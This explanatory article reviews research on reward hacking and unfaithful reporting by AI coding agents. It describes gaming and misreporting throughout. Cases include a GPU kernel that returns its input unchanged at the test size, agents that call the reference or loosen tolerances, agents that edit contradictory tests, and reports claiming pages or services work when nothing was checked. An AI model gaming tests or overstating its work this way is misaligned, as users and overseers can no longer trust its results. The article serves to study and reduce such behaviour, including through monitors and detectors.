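| Honest error | A kernel uses a formula that loses accuracy on large numbers | The code attempts the whole task, and nothing in it depends on the tests |
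| Fitting to the test inputs | A kernel ignores negative numbers because the tests contain none | The code gives right answers only for the sizes or values in the tests |
| Deliberate bypass | An agent edits a failing test despite instructions not to | The record of its actions shows the edit |
| Unchecked success | An agent reports that a page works without opening it | The commands it ran don't support the report |

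Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task it was meant to measure. The term covers deliberately bypassing tests and many cases of fitting code to the test inputs, but not honest mistakes.

Hidden tests, which the model never sees, can show that a program is wrong but not why. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, counts a program as a hack only if it passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, and a monitor that reads the program and both sets of tests judges that the model cheated.

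*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, instead measures reward hacking by the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests. In one database task, the visible tests check three kinds of query separately, while the hidden tests can combine them. An agent could honestly build all three and still make a mistake in how they work together, so the gap can include errors as well as hacks.

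It also matters whether the agent reports what it did. *Truthgate* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had to fix bugs although one test contradicted the others. In 12 runs, the instructions did not forbid editing tests. A label based only on the model's actions counted nine of these runs as false claims of success, but the model reported editing the contradictory test in all nine. In 36 runs under three sets of instructions, it never hid a failure, so the rate of hidden failures for this model and setup is probably below about 8%.

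### How selection produces wrong programs

Even if no agent cheats, most of the programs that pass a test can be wrong. Suppose a check accepts every correct program and misses 16.9% of wrong ones. That figure is KernelBench's miss rate for deliberately inserted faults, borrowed here only as an illustration. The faults that models make may be easier or harder to catch. If a share p of attempts is right, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

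0.169(1 − p) / (p + 0.169(1 − p))

For 1,000 attempts, this gives:

| Attempts that are right | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 17 | 2% |
| 50% | 500 | 85 | 14% |
| 10% | 100 | 152 | 60% |
| 1% | 10 | 167 | 94% |

The same check therefore looks reliable on easy tasks and almost useless on very hard ones. Even with a much better check that missed only 1% of wrong programs, about half of the accepted programs would still be wrong if only 1% of attempts were right.

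The calculation also applies to an agent that keeps trying until it passes, if its attempts are independent. An agent that is right on one attempt in ten would need about four attempts on average and would finish with a wrong program 60% of the time, even if it tried to solve the task properly every time.

Choosing the fastest program makes this worse. Suppose an agent writes four correct kernels and one that skips the computation, and all five pass the tests. Only a fifth of its attempts are wrong, but it submits the wrong one because that one runs fastest.

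### Shortcuts in GPU kernels

KernelBench-Verified (Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) asked seven models for five versions of each kernel and kept the fastest that passed. The models wrote each version in one step and could not run it, though the prompt included the code that generates the test inputs. The results are therefore about models rather than agents.

GPT-5.5 used this information in its kernel for ReLU, which should replace negative numbers with zero. If the input had the dimensions used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged. All the test numbers were between 0 and 1, so this gave the right answer and scored a 374-fold speedup. For inputs of any other size, the kernel computed ReLU properly.

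The code contains a working kernel and skips it only at the test size, which is unlikely to be an honest mistake. Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate reward hacking. It could also be an attempt to optimise for the inputs in the prompt, but the task was to replace ReLU, and the code gives wrong answers for negative numbers at that size.

The benchmark's hidden tests use four input distributions: the standard inputs, and the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the ReLU shortcut. All four keep the original array sizes, because writing a kernel for one size is a normal way to make it faster. Tests that changed only the size would miss the ReLU shortcut, since the genuine kernel would run.

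The hidden tests affected a problem if at least one of the seven models produced a kernel that passed the standard check but failed a hidden one. These tests alone affected 11.6% of the 250 problems, and another 2.4% were affected by both the tests and a fairer speed comparison with PyTorch. The 11.6% therefore doesn't measure the share of kernels that were wrong, still less the rate of cheating.

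Some of these failures look like honest errors. One of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, which is quick but can lose accuracy when the two are close. The kernel passed on the standard inputs, but its output was wrong by up to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

A suspiciously fast kernel can also be correct. The answer to three tasks is always zero, and GPT-5.5 returned zeros, with apparent speedups of 34 to 235 times. Zhang and colleagues removed these tasks because the fault was in the benchmark.

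The researchers then examined the 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still ran faster than PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reviewed the code separately, and both flagged the same six kernels. The researchers cleared two that were just written for a fixed size and confirmed the other four as hacks, 0.9% of the kernels examined.

Even those four are not clear evidence of cheating:

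- A kernel for running products stops when the product reaches zero and fills in zeros for the rest. This is right for all ordinary numbers, and can differ from PyTorch only if a NaN or an infinity comes later.
- A kernel for a loss function reads a list of targets along the wrong axis. The result is an average over about a billion random entries, so the mistake hardly changes it. The paper itself calls this a bug in one place.
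- A third kernel replaces a final rescaling step with a constant, which is right unless one of the groups it rescales is empty or nearly so.
- The last one starts a neural network from zeros instead of random numbers. This made it only about 2% faster, and Zhang and colleagues call the case borderline.

The low figure of 0.9% is evidence against faking being general. But it was calculated after the hidden tests had removed kernels such as the ReLU shortcut, so it doesn't measure how often the models tried a shortcut.

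### Sham solutions and missing threads

The evidence of deliberate bypass is clearer for agents that could run code and change the files around it. Martínez and Sorensen used agents to write verified kernels in the language Kuiper, and report that the agents repeatedly produced sham solutions early in the project. Some called the PyTorch reference. Others did the computation outside the verified kernel, or replaced the benchmark's check with one that used a more convenient tolerance.

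The researchers banned these methods in writing and required every solution to use KernelBench's own checker. They also told the agents that the goal was to improve Kuiper, not just to complete the tasks, so some of the shams may have come from an unclear goal. A separate "skeptic" agent sometimes looked for suspicious solutions. Martínez and Sorensen say the shams took up a significant part of the agents' and reviewers' time but don't say how many there were.

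Only the use of convenient tolerances exploited a weakness of floating-point tests. An agent could call the reference program just as easily if the task were to sort a list. Most of the exploits that KernelBench's makers have documented, such as distorting the timing or writing a kernel and never calling it, also depend on how the benchmark runs programs, not on rounding.

The evidence of faking in concurrent code is weaker. In the CONCUR benchmark, only 0.9% of the programs used a single thread where the task required several. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a vehicle-tracking program stored locations in a structure that several threads could safely share, but its main method only set up two vehicles and stopped.

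Huang and colleagues added a thread counter to catch programs that avoided concurrency, because their checker would otherwise have accepted them. The models rarely wrote such programs, even though doing so was an easy way to pass. But the models got no feedback from the checker, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do after repeated failures.

### Reports of work that nobody checked

For interfaces, the main evidence comes from what agents tell their users. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

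Several of their examples concern web pages. One user wanted a card to show the reason for an error, but the agent edited a list on the settings page instead and reported that the card would show the reason. Another agent said a list had infinite scrolling, although users had to press a "Load more" button. A third switched one form to a dropdown and reported that all the changes were in place, but other controls on the page still used text boxes. Opening the pages would probably have revealed all three mistakes.

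Agents also make unfounded reports about work other than interfaces. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and said the plugin should start normally, but it froze as soon as the user tried it. Another reported that a new version was running and healthy, but the health check had tested the old version. The 37.2% figure covers all kinds of work, with no separate rate for interfaces.

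The figure also doesn't measure how often agents lie. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Many of these agents had made real changes and run real tests, but claimed more than the tests could show.

Agents sometimes don't look at a page even when they can. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that declined to take a screenshot although it had a browser tool for taking one. This doesn't show that the agent falsely claimed to have looked.

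Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions, in which developers objected 16,118 times to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these cases, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time, but the overall rate of objections fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. The count also leaves out problems that developers did not notice.

*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compares the agents' final reports with records of their work. In the building and optimisation tasks, the records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code, or for a way of using it, that had never been run in its final form. Overconfidence could explain these overstatements as well as deception could.

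Newer models don't always report problems more reliably. In its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "Blocker Deception". The finding covers unreported obstacles in general, so it doesn't show that the models are worse at interfaces.

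### Comparison with ordinary code

Agents also cheat on ordinary code when the tests give exact answers. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, and told models to follow the task and not to edit the tests. A program could pass only by violating the task, so the pass rate was the cheating rate.

Suppose an agent must write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test has been altered so that the function must classify 7 as not prime to pass. The agent can pass by editing the test or adding a special case for 7. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of short programming problems altered this way, but 76% of larger repairs to real software projects. When the larger repairs instead had tests that contradicted one another, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%.

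These rates are for tasks with no honest way to pass, so they would probably be much lower on normal tasks. The models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. But the experiment shows that agents can cheat even without a loose tolerance, an untested schedule or a matter of taste to exploit.

The figures in the table measure different things:

| Source | Code | What the figure counts | Result |
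|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPU kernels | Problems affected only by the hidden tests | 11.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fast GPU kernels that passed the hidden tests | Confirmed hacks | 0.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | Concurrent Java programs | Programs that used only one thread | 0.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Short problems with one altered answer | GPT-5 programs that passed | 2.9% |
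| Zhong and colleagues | Larger repairs with one altered answer | GPT-5 programs that passed | 76% |
| Yang and colleagues | All kinds of real coding work | Reports with an unfaithful claim | 37.2% |

The highest cheating rate comes from an experiment on ordinary code that made honest success impossible, so it doesn't show that faking is more common in such code. A fair comparison would give the same agents equally hard tasks of each type, with the same instructions and access to the tests. Researchers would then have to read the code and the records to tell cheating from error.

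Weak tests could make coding agents fake correctness more or less often. An honest attempt may pass a weak test even if the program is wrong, so the agent has less need to cheat. But training a model with such tests can reward shortcuts as well as real solutions.

Faking is also easier to measure in GPU kernels than in concurrent code or interfaces, because a researcher can generate new inputs and check the results automatically against the PyTorch reference. For concurrent code, the researcher also has to find a schedule that exposes the fault, and for an interface, someone or something has to judge the page. This difference could explain why so many of the known examples are GPU kernels. The evidence supports the claim that weak tests let wrong programs through, but not that agents fake more often in these three areas.

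### What reduces cheating

Clearer instructions and a way to stop both reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench, though the effects varied. The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain the problem if a test was wrong. With the option to stop, it could also end the task by asking for a person to intervene. All the tasks in this table had tests that contradicted one another:

| Change | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
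|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions, short problems | o3 | More than 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions, larger repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions, larger repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop, larger repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop, larger repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told models both to follow the task and to pass every test, which was impossible. Some of the cheating under those instructions may reflect a choice between conflicting orders. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time on the short problems when the instructions did not tell them to pass every test. The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the other two models.

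According to OpenAI's announcement, adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex, also substantially reduced the number of obstacles that the new models left out of their reports.

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, partly because an agent is unlikely to guess the wrong answer a test expects without seeing the test. Hiding the tests also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored normal performance and worked well at reducing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Read-only access did not stop models from writing special cases for the tests.

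Hidden tests can also lose their value if agents get feedback from them. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent told which hidden inputs its kernel failed on could adjust the kernel to those inputs without fixing the fault. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on solvable repairs from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on the impossible versions from 33% to 38%.

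Zhang and colleagues also hid the test inputs while a model wrote new kernels for the four problems with confirmed hacks. None of these kernels repeated the old shortcut. A fresh attempt could have avoided the shortcut by chance, so four problems are weak evidence that hiding the inputs was the cause.

**Independent checking.** In ImpossibleBench, model monitors detected 86–89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger repairs. Giving a monitor specific things to look for can help. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in an agent's report with the agent's records, using a list of common kinds of false claim. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When the same model was only asked to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of its warnings were correct.

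A detector that only reads records can't find a fault that no command or test revealed. Some *AgentSWE* reports contain assurances about code that nobody had run in its final form. The most direct way to check those assurances would be to run the delivered files.
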